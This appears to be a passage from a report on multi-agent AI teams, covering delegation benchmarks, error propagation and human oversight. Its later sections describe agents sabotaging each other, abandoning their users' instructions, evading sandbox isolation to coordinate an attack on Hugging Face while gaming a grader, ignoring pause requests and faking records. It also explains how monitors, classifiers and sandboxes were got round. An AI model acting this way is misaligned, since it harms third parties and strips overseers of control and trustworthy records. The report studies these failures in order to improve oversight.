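*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test how well a model leads a team, rather than how well it does the work itself. It uses 400 samples across eight kinds of task. Three mainly test dividing the work: downloading files, understanding long collections of texts, and solving hard mathematics problems. Three test assigning it: reviewing papers from several angles, finding the cause of a computer failure, and a treasure hunt whose players have different roles. The last two, writing long surveys and searching the web to fill in a table, test combining the results.

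The lead agent could not use tools or answer a task itself, and the researchers hid part of the material from it. It had to create subagents and choose a model for each from a fixed pool, based on short descriptions of each model's strengths. These restrictions made it harder for a strong model to get a good score by doing the work itself.

GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 50.49 out of 100, and came first on six of the eight tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on the other two, the reviews and the long surveys.

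| Model | Average as lead agent | Average alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.49 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.51 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.05 | 23.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.81 | – |
| GPT-5-mini | – | 24.41 |

On these averages, teams do about twice as well as single agents, but the single agents were the models from the subagent pool, which are mostly small and cheap. GPT-5.4 never attempted the tasks alone, so the benchmark doesn't show that a strong model does better with a team than without one.

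Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model with both scores, and it gained about 9 points as a lead agent. Even this comparison isn't clean, because it could hand work to other models that might be better at a particular task. It did slightly worse with a team on two of the eight tasks, downloading files and finding the cause of failures.

The lead agent's own knowledge may still have affected the results, even though it was barred from doing the work. Qwen3-30B was the weakest lead agent overall but scored 69 on mathematics, where no model in the pool scored above 32 alone. Dividing the problems may have helped a great deal, but the lead agent may also have worked out parts of the solutions while writing its briefs.

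#### Combining results is the weakest skill

Gao and colleagues also had a language model score each lead agent on how well it divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. Lead agents scored lowest overall on combining results, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The lead agent in the seqtk example also failed at this step. Training a lead agent to start subagents well therefore solves only part of the problem.

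Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Gao and colleagues measured the savings by comparing how long a run took with how long its parts would have taken one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. The researchers attribute the difference to waiting and repeated work. Higher costs generally went with better results on mathematics and downloads, but not on five of the other tasks.

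#### A trained lead agent in an unfamiliar team

Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten lead agents, although its training for the role is the best documented. It came second on two of the tasks that depend on assigning work, the treasure hunt and the computer failures. But it came eighth at downloading files and ninth at wide search, both of which Moonshot used in its training.

This result is a reason to doubt that a model trained to lead one kind of team will automatically be good at leading another, which Claw Groups would require. It doesn't show that PARL failed, because Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 to lead subagents based on its own models and to use tools itself, whereas *SwarmBench* gave it other models as subagents and took its tools away. Small differences in rank also mean little with about 50 samples per task.

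Gao and colleagues tried improving lead agents without training them. Their method, SwarmExp, goes through records of earlier runs, extracts useful procedures, tricks and notes on what each subagent model does well, and adds them to the lead agent's context. They report consistent improvements on several of the tasks. Such notes cost less than training and are easier for people to read and correct, but they take up room in the context window.

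### What developers tell models about subagents

Developers who use a finished model can't retrain it, so they steer its delegation through instructions and settings. The main problem now seems to be too much delegation rather than too little. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says developers may notice the model starting more subagents than a task needs, and tells them to specify when it should use subagents. Codex also started more subagents than needed in Lyu and colleagues' tests.

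Anthropic doesn't explain where the habit comes from. One possible cause is training on difficult tasks, which Moonshot says had a similar side effect in Kimi K3. Because its training emphasised long, hard tasks, Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. Moonshot advises developers to set explicit limits in the model's instructions.

Anthropic also tells developers to review instructions they wrote for earlier models. An instruction written to encourage an older model to use subagents could make a newer one delegate too much, so instructions about dividing work can go out of date just as fixed scaffolds do.

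In July 2026, Willison (2026) described having Claude choose a cheaper model for each coding subtask. A mid-sized model does substantial programming and a small one makes trivial edits, while the main model handles design and review. He reported getting a lot done while using up his allowance for the most expensive model more slowly. This is one developer's impression, but the division is sensible because the agent that reviews the work also has the user's instructions.

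The lead agent's brief still has to include any relevant information the subagent doesn't otherwise receive. For example, Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring code and planning start without the project's instruction files, which keeps them fast and cheap. The lead agent therefore has to pass on any rule in those files that matters for the subtask.

Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend drawing the dependency graph before starting any subagents and checking which files each task will read or change.

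Developers can also set Claude Fable 5.2's effort level, which affects how long it thinks and how many tokens it uses. Anthropic recommends low effort for fast subagents with well-specified tasks, and high effort for hard coding and long unattended runs. But at low and medium effort, the model is more likely to stop before finishing. A developer who lowers the effort level to save money may therefore get half-finished subtasks, and the lead agent may not notice if the subagent's summary sounds complete. Anthropic's remedy is to instruct the agent not to stop while it still has work to do for the user, so at least part of the fifth decision currently depends on the prompt.

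## How mistakes pass through teams of agents

A half-finished subtask does little harm if the next agent notices it. It reaches the finished product when later agents accept it and build on it. In the payment job, a mistake could get through in at least three ways:

1. The lead agent chooses a wrong subtask. It has an agent delete the old provider's code as soon as checkout works, and that agent does exactly as it was told.
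2. An agent misses a fact. The refund agent skims the documentation and overlooks the refund rule.
3. Nobody checks a result. An agent moves half of the saved cards, reports that it has moved them all, and the lead agent believes it.

If the tests cover only new orders, they might still pass, and the shop would discover the problem when a customer asked for a refund. A person dividing the job could have avoided the first mistake, but only if they already knew the refund rule. The other two mistakes happen after the job is divided, whether a person or the agents divided it.

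### Rejecting, correcting or adopting a mistake

An agent that receives a mistake can reject it, correct it or adopt it. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this by running each team twice on the same question, once with an error planted in its material, and comparing every agent's input and output. In a much simplified version of their model, each agent passes on a share m of the error it receives, so a chain of k agents passes on a share mᵏ of the original error.

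Suppose each agent multiplies the error it receives by a factor m. If m is 0.6, three agents in a row pass on about 22% of the original error. If agents elaborate on what they read, m can be greater than 1, and an m of 1.2 makes the error grow by about 73% over three agents. When an error reaches the same agent by two routes, the two contributions add up.

Yu and colleagues used their full model to find the agent most in need of help and gave that agent extra evidence to read. This raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. Since they compared this with giving no agent any evidence, much of the gain may come from the evidence rather than from choosing the right agent.

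Agents rarely seem to test each other's claims unless something makes them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported that four news outlets agreed, without opening any of them. Another wrote in a legal document that nobody had provided an expert's report, when an agent it had never contacted had it.

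These agents worked for different people or organisations and couldn't see each other's files, so checking was harder than in a team with a shared repository. But a person could have prevented the error about the missing report, because lead agents mostly contacted others when the task specified which agent held a document.

Fixing the order of tasks in advance doesn't make agents check each other's work more. In a pipeline described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

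### The arithmetic of many subtasks

Suppose a job has ten subtasks, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If checks catch and repair 80% of the mistakes, the error rate for each subtask falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all ten are right rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

With n subtasks, an error rate of e and checks that catch a share c of the errors, the chance that everything is right is

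(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

The table uses an error rate of 5%.

| Subtasks | No checks | Checks catch 43% | Checks catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 56% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 23% | 61% |

The middle column is there because 80% may be too high for AI reviewers. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors. Newer reviewers may find more, and tests or proof checkers may catch far more where they exist, but errors are harder to repair than to find.

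The formula isn't an argument against teams, because a single agent working through the same ten subtasks faces the same odds. It does show when splitting the work further is worthwhile. Twenty subtasks at 97.5% each are all right about as often as ten at 95%, so cutting every subtask in two helps only if it more than halves the error rate. Handovers between agents can push the error rate the other way. (The error-amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 from the Google and MIT study measure something else, so they can't go into this formula.)

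The formula also leaves out who chose the subtasks. A better division might lower e, but the formula doesn't cover subtasks that nobody thought of. Even if all five of the shop's original subtasks were done correctly, the payment job would still fail without the new database field.

### Copies of one model share their mistakes

Agents often make related mistakes, especially when they are copies of one model with similar contexts. When they work on different subtasks, this can raise the chance that every subtask is done correctly. Ten agents that are each right 95% of the time would all be right about 60% of the time if their mistakes were independent. If they always succeeded or failed together, all ten would be right 95% of the time and all ten would be wrong the other 5%.

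Checking suffers most when agents make related mistakes. Three reviewers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 0.8% if they are independent, but the full 20% if they are copies that miss the same errors, because the second and third reviews catch nothing new.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of independent opinions,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of opinions and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.906 between two answers from the same model. Thirty such answers are worth

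30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

independent ones. For a panel of nine AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

One possible remedy is to use a different model as the reviewer. In Song's experiment, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two by Claude. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

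Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so as models improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may not be more independent.

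Song also reanalysed the data from *Cross-Context Review*, the earlier study that favoured reviewing in a fresh session. After excluding one run with doubtful records, Song found that the advantage over reviewing in the original session was only 1.5 points and not statistically significant. This weakens the independent support for Cognition's practice of giving its reviewer a clean context.

#### When every agent is right and the group is wrong

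A group can also fail when each agent acts sensibly on correct information. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two servers, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. The larger server had just recovered from a failure. When the researchers showed nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents evidence of the recovery, every agent chose the larger server in all 24 trials. It completed six jobs while the smaller one stood idle, although together they could have completed eight.

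All five models tested left some capacity unused. With two of them, giving each agent a different number, without explanation, was enough to spread the jobs out. Agents that act alike can cause much more waste. In one run of an Anthropic experiment with a shared queue, agents submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. In Ezaki and colleagues' case, a person or a simple program could have avoided the waste by assigning the jobs to servers.

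### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known classification of such failures. Human experts studied 150 records of agents at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. The researchers then had a language model classify the failures in 1,642 records from seven systems using the same types.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
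|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Agents ignore requirements, repeat steps or don't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Agents don't ask about unclear instructions, keep back information or ignore what others tell them |
| Verification | 23.5% | Agents stop too early, or check the result incompletely or wrongly |

These percentages are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often the systems fail, and they depend on which systems the researchers chose. Those systems ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, which makes the percentages a poor guide to current agents, though Shekkizhar and colleagues still see several of the same failures in recent agents.

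The catalogue gives little reason to prefer having people divide the work among agents. ChatDev, one of the seven systems, failed in these ways even though people had written its roles.

Fixed roles may even cause some failures. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found that agents with fixed roles often kept following outdated instructions when they should have stopped to ask. They did worst with partial, moderately ambiguous instructions, because their attempts to adapt clashed with their roles. They could follow clear instructions, and very vague ones left them free to adapt. The shop's original five subtasks are partial in this sense, since they give the refund agent a definite job that turns out to be slightly wrong.

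### When no agent is responsible for the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to goals that don't belong to any one subtask when a team replaces a single agent. Each software team had a manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. People set these roles, but the manager chose the eight subtasks. The programmers could not message one another.

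In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made sure that no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least

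(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Stronger models don't always make less safe teams. A second job, recommending 50 news articles, involved a trade-off between getting views and limiting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this job, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer can't assume that a model's teams will behave well on one job because they did on another.

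#### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. Programming agents in the teams often tested only their own part, so none of them saw the complete program sending sick patients home. Agents that did see this were less likely to fix it than an agent working alone.

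To measure the effect, the researchers had a model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm, and tried to fix it. On the sepsis job, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points, so the behaviours account for about 84% of the original gap.

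On the news job, these behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than controlling them, so even the 84% doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

#### Which remedies worked

The table shows how many percentage points each of several changes added to an ordinary team's safety score, averaged over the five models. For comparison, the last row shows how much higher the single agents scored.

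| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers. The manager put it in charge of the whole program's safety and let it change any file. The safety specification was written by the manager before dividing the work and shared with every programmer. The specification didn't make agents test more, so it probably worked by making each of them more cautious. Each remedy was unreliable by itself. For example, the safety lead's gain on the news job could easily be due to chance.

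Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling programmers to report concerns to the manager. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably work either, which fits the explanation that shared responsibility is the problem.

The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten requests, ranging from waste management at a car plant to getting around sanctions. Another model rated the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7. Teams running Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower than a single agent, as did some Opus 4.7 teams. The gaps were smaller for the other models. With Opus 4.1, an ethics lead with authority over the team raised the score above the single agent's, and adding a written specification worked best.

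A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treated every patient for sepsis would catch every case but also treat patients who don't have it. The experiments used only Claude models and pairs of goals deliberately chosen so that both couldn't be met, so the gaps may be smaller in ordinary work.

A person who divided the job into the same eight subtasks and left nobody in charge of the whole would probably have got a similar result. People can put one agent in charge of the whole and still let the agents divide up the rest of the work themselves. In the payment job, they could make one agent responsible for making sure that any customer can get a refund within 60 days, and let it change any other agent's code.

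### One agent for each person

Agents can also interfere with each other when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this by comparing teams in which each person had their own agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. It used 77 scenarios in four settings where people share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar.

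The teams did worse overall than the coordinator in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing an overnight computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible value, while the coordinator achieved 64%. When developers' agents had to get code changes merged before a deadline, the teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

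Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever used the computing budget fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In group orders, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it ordered before the message reached its context.

Paliskara and colleagues used a different remedy for each problem. For the group orders, they blocked the final step until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had failed, while simply rerunning them fixed 46%. For the code changes, they told the agents which changes mattered most and had a lead tell the owner of the least important one to drop out. The teams then achieved 97% of the best value, though the Opus 5 agents did about as well when told only the priorities.

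People had divided the work here by giving each user a separate agent, which was part of the problem. A different kind of human decision, about which work should come first, helped with the code changes.

### Facts that only one agent knows

Agents can fail to use information that only one of them has, even when they all work for the same person. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test in which groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted for one. The facts available to all four favoured the worse option, but facts available only to individual agents should have led the group to choose the better one.

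Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could judge the evidence well enough when they had all of it.

Groups of people make the same mistake, either because nobody mentions the deciding fact or because the person who knows it gives in once the others agree. The refund agent could also give in if three other agents had accepted the original plan.

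Making agents more sceptical might not help. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A more sceptical agent might do better on this test, but it might also dismiss a report from the only agent with important information.

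Having a person divide the work wouldn't necessarily have helped the groups of four, because people had decided which facts each agent received. It would help if the person gave all the relevant facts to the agent making the decision. That is possible for a hiring choice, but much harder in a large software project, where nobody knows beforehand which facts will matter.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

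Anthropic also set three agents to work on one program and told each to translate it into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first, and they couldn't all succeed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work.

Anthropic ran 120 four-hour trials per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most trials either ended with one agent forcing the others out or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of trials ended in a truce, though in some of those one agent first won by force and then gave up its advantage. In several, the agents agreed to keep whichever version ran best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users.

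In this experiment, the way people divided the work caused the failure. Someone who had seen all three instructions together would have noticed the conflict before any agent started. The agents could not know which language the program's owner wanted. In many of the truces, they undid the damage, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

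## Human oversight of work that agents divide themselves

Agents that run into a conflict can ask a person to step in, as many did in Anthropic's translation experiment. This helps only if the person can work out what the agents have been doing, which is harder when the agents chose the subtasks themselves.

### What an overseer loses

When people define the subtasks, they can approve the plan before work begins. The shop's owner could read the five payment subtasks, see that the last one deletes the old provider's code, and ask for a backup first. If agents choose the subtasks, the owner may hear about a change to the order database only after an agent has made it. But approval protects the shop less than it seems to, because the owner would probably have approved the original five subtasks when nobody yet knew about the refund rule.

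Fixed roles also make it easier to restrict access to data and audit agents' work. If one agent always moves the saved cards, the shop can give card data to that agent alone, and an auditor can compare its work from one month to the next. When agents choose their own roles, the agent that handles cards in one run may write the accounts report in the next. The shop then has to give card data to every agent that might need it, or have the scaffold grant access task by task.

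Responsibility for a mistake is also harder to assign when agents divide the work themselves. Suppose an agent deletes the old refund code too early. In a fixed workflow, the person who wrote that step made the decision. In a self-directing team, the agent followed a brief written by the lead agent, and a person may have told the lead agent only to finish the move. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that whoever delegates a task has to divide it and also settle who may act, who is responsible for the work and who is accountable for the outcome.

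An agent can be responsible for finishing a subtask, but it can't repay customers or answer to a regulator, so the shop stays accountable even for decisions that nobody there made or knew about. Diffusion of responsibility could then affect people as well as agents if the developer and the owner each assume that the other has checked.

Long chains of delegation add to the problem. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations to describe the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. If every agent in a chain carries out any request that isn't plainly forbidden, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass down the whole chain.

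### The argument for steps that people can read

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought made a general case for readable steps. They compared two ways of building an AI system. People can break a task into steps they understand and supervise those steps, or developers can train the system on how good its final results are and leave the steps to the system. One of their examples of the first approach was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no series of similar telescopes to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

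Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two main reasons for supervising the steps. For some tasks, such as long-range forecasts, the results arrive too late to help much with training or checking. And a system trained on results may learn to exploit flaws in how people measure them, which becomes more dangerous as the system gets more capable.

This argument supports using steps that people can follow, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. An agent can choose steps that are easy to follow, and a person can write a step such as "handle refunds" that hides most of the decisions. The argument also matters less where a result is easy to check. Nobody had to read 13 million lines of Lean to know that the first Fermat proof was valid. But in the payment job, tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, which may not include a return on day 59.

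Readable steps still take time to read. If N agents each finish a subtask every w minutes, and a person needs r minutes to review one, the job needs

N × r / w

people reviewing without a break. Suppose a subtask takes 30 minutes and a review takes 3. Four agents then need 0.4 of a reviewer, and 1,000 agents need 100 reviewers.

Managers face a similar limit on how many workers they can supervise well, called the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues note that this limit depends on the task, and that more critical work needs closer and more expensive oversight. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures that include oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene.

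If someone can tell which subtasks could do the most damage, reviewing those makes more sense than reviewing a random sample. Random sampling would save time, but a reviewer who reads one subtask in twenty has a 95% chance of missing any particular mistake.

### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

Even an overseer who checked every agent could miss a problem. In the payment job, one agent might add customers' addresses to an error log to trace failed refunds. Another might let an outside support firm read the log, which until then held nothing private. Each change is reasonable by itself, but together they give the firm customers' addresses.

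Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that many safety properties of individual agents don't carry over to groups. A group may lack a safety property that all its members have, or have a dangerous ability that none of them has. Checks on individual agents can miss harm that is spread across several of them.

A group of agents may not accept correction even when each agent in it does. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, cites research by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which this happens. In practice, it could happen when agents share a task list. If a person stops the agent that is deleting the old refund code, another agent may treat the task as abandoned, claim it and finish it. The person has to withdraw the task as well as stop the agent.

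People who divide a job themselves can also create the error-log problem, but with a fixed workflow they can study once how the parts interact and use what they learn in every later run. Agents that divide the work differently each time may combine the parts in ways nobody has studied.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many agents at OpenAI organised themselves without permission. They were taking a hacking test in which each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task. Agents found a way to exchange messages, and many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

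METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic grader. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader in use didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

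The agents divided up this unauthorised work among themselves. While it was active, one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, an agent had received work traceable to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also got in each other's way, and some ignored requests to pause.

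People had originally assigned one task to each agent, with no contact between agents, but the agents abandoned this division. Fixing the subtasks beforehand is therefore no protection unless something also keeps agents to them.

#### Why the agents followed one another

OpenAI trains some of its models to work in teams and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training models to act as subagents played an important part in making them defer to other agents.

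In its own account, OpenAI writes that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. For example, one agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that this was unauthorised. But when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, the first treated it as permission.

The explanation is plausible, but outsiders haven't tested it. Wijk and colleagues heard a similar explanation suggested by one researcher, but they could not pursue it because the causes in training were outside the agreed scope of their investigation.

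If the explanation is right, developers face a difficult trade-off. A useful subagent accepts a brief from its lead agent without much argument, but the same habit may lead it to accept instructions from an agent with no authority over it. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Some agents already distrusted such instructions in July, when they read the message board, judged that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

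#### What the incident shows about authorised teams

This coordination was unsanctioned, and OpenAI ran the tests without its product safeguards or the monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often an authorised team would do something similar while working on a legitimate job under monitoring.

The agents involved may also have been easier to recruit than agents in general because, as Anderson notes, an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat.

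OpenAI's later tests suggest that the missing safeguards would have made a large difference. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by as much as a factor of 100 or more when OpenAI tested it with ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. But this is the company's own estimate, made after its investigators had used hindsight to make the monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

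An alert also has to reach someone who understands it. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board or understand why such communication mattered. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

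The incident shows that hundreds of agents can set up a working division of labour that nobody designed for them. It also shows that instructions alone are a weak limit, since agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Both findings matter for authorised teams, whose agents can communicate from the start.

### Records that people can read afterwards

Self-directing teams need not be hard to inspect, because people can read the record the agents use to share work. In the payment job, a task database could show which agent added the new field, when, and which subtasks had to wait for it. A dependency graph would let the owner trace a failed refund back through the tasks behind it. A single agent that kept its plan in its context might leave a less convenient record.

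But the Hugging Face investigation shows how hard it can be to use such records. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They used roughly $400,000 worth of model time in six days and had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents. These agents made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so the researchers worry that the summaries were too charitable.

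Records can also be false. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the actions shown. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of such faking, but it is a good reason to keep the official record where agents can't change it. A task list that agents maintain themselves helps them coordinate, but it is weaker evidence of what they did.

### Plans written as programs

Claude Code's dynamic workflows, the feature in which Claude writes a script to run many subagents, can give people back a plan to approve. Anthropic describes the procedure like this:

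1. The user describes a task, and Claude writes a script that determines which subagents will start, in what order, and how the script will use their results.
2. Claude Code shows the user the planned phases. The user can read the whole script, comment on it, approve it or cancel.
3. Separate software runs the script in the background. The user can look up each subagent's instructions, recent actions and result, and can stop it.
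4. Claude Code saves the script from every run, so the user can compare it with an earlier one.

For the payment job, the script might start four subagents at once and, once their tests pass, start a fifth to delete the old provider's code. Although Claude chose these subtasks, the owner can read the script before any work begins and require a person to approve the deletion.

This protection has gaps. Many owners can't read a program, and those who can may approve it without reading it. A script may build one subagent's instructions from another's results, so nobody can read those instructions beforehand. When developers run Claude Code unattended inside their own software, it never shows the approval prompt, though permission rules still apply. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* notes that an organisation's administrators can disable dynamic workflows.

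Approval beforehand is also hard to combine with a plan that can change. If Claude rewrites the script after an agent finds the refund rule, someone has to read the script again, although comparing it with the saved version should make this quicker.

Claude Code also partly addresses the problem of agents that defer to each other. In its automatic mode, a model called a classifier decides which actions an agent may take without asking the user. When the classifier reviews a workflow's subagent, it doesn't treat the script's instructions as a request from the user, so an instruction to delete something doesn't count as the user's permission.

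### Three layers of protection in the Fermat run

In Anthropic's 1,000-agent Fermat run, each agent's sandbox connected only to a gateway, which passed requests to the Claude model, the code repository and the shared database. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor later reviewed every action the agents took.

Martin argues that no single layer of safeguards is enough to contain a team of agents. The Hugging Face incident supports this. OpenAI's agents also worked in sandboxes, but they could all reach a shared service, which they used as a message board. A check before each action might have stopped some of what followed, and a review of completed actions might have found the message board sooner.

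These layers are still weaker against harm that no single action reveals. A classifier that looks at one command at a time would probably allow both changes in the error-log example. A later review could catch the problem, but only if it covered both agents' changes together. Anderson recommends that the monitor be a different model from the agents it reviews, ideally from a different family, because copies of one model may all go wrong in the same situation.

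Work on a mathematical proof is also unusually easy to contain. The agents needed nothing from the internet, their mistakes could not affect any customers, and Lean checked the result. By contrast, the payment agents need access to at least the new provider's test system, and someone eventually has to let their code handle real payments.

### Splitting work until someone can check it

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose that the difficulty of checking a task should affect how agents divide it. If nobody can verify the result of a subtask, the agent that is delegating should split it further, until a test, a proof checker or a person can verify each part. A lead agent following this rule would not delegate "handle refunds" as one subtask. It might split it into four:

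1. refund an order that the new provider charged;
2. refund an order that the old provider charged;
3. refuse a refund after 60 days;
4. record each refund in the accounts.

A test can check the result of each part. Splitting the work this way may also reveal the refund rule earlier, because an agent writing a test for the second part has to find out which company can return the money. But this works only if the lead agent realises that old orders are a separate case.

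A drawback of the rule is that more subtasks mean more handovers. Four correct parts can also fail when combined, so the team still needs to test the complete refund process. Some questions, such as whether 60 days is a fair limit for returns, have no parts that a test can check.

Tomašev and colleagues also consider whether a task is reversible. An agent can delete a draft email, for example, but can't take back one it has sent. They argue that irreversible tasks need stricter limits on who may act. They also want agents to be able to challenge a request that is permitted but ambiguous, or ask a person about it. The refund agent should do this when it finds the rule, even though its brief doesn't forbid it from continuing.

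An agent that asks about everything would exhaust its overseer, and one that has learned to comply may not ask at all. Tomašev and colleagues suggest matching the amount of oversight to the task. Routine work in a stable setting can have fixed checkpoints, while uncertain work needs agents that call on a person when something unexpected happens. Their paper proposes a framework without testing it, so it doesn't show how reliably agents would recognise unexpected events.

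### Who controls the agents

The Australian report is more concerned with who is able to act when something goes wrong. Reid and colleagues, of the Gradient Institute, wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and it doesn't commit the government to any policy. They separate three settings:

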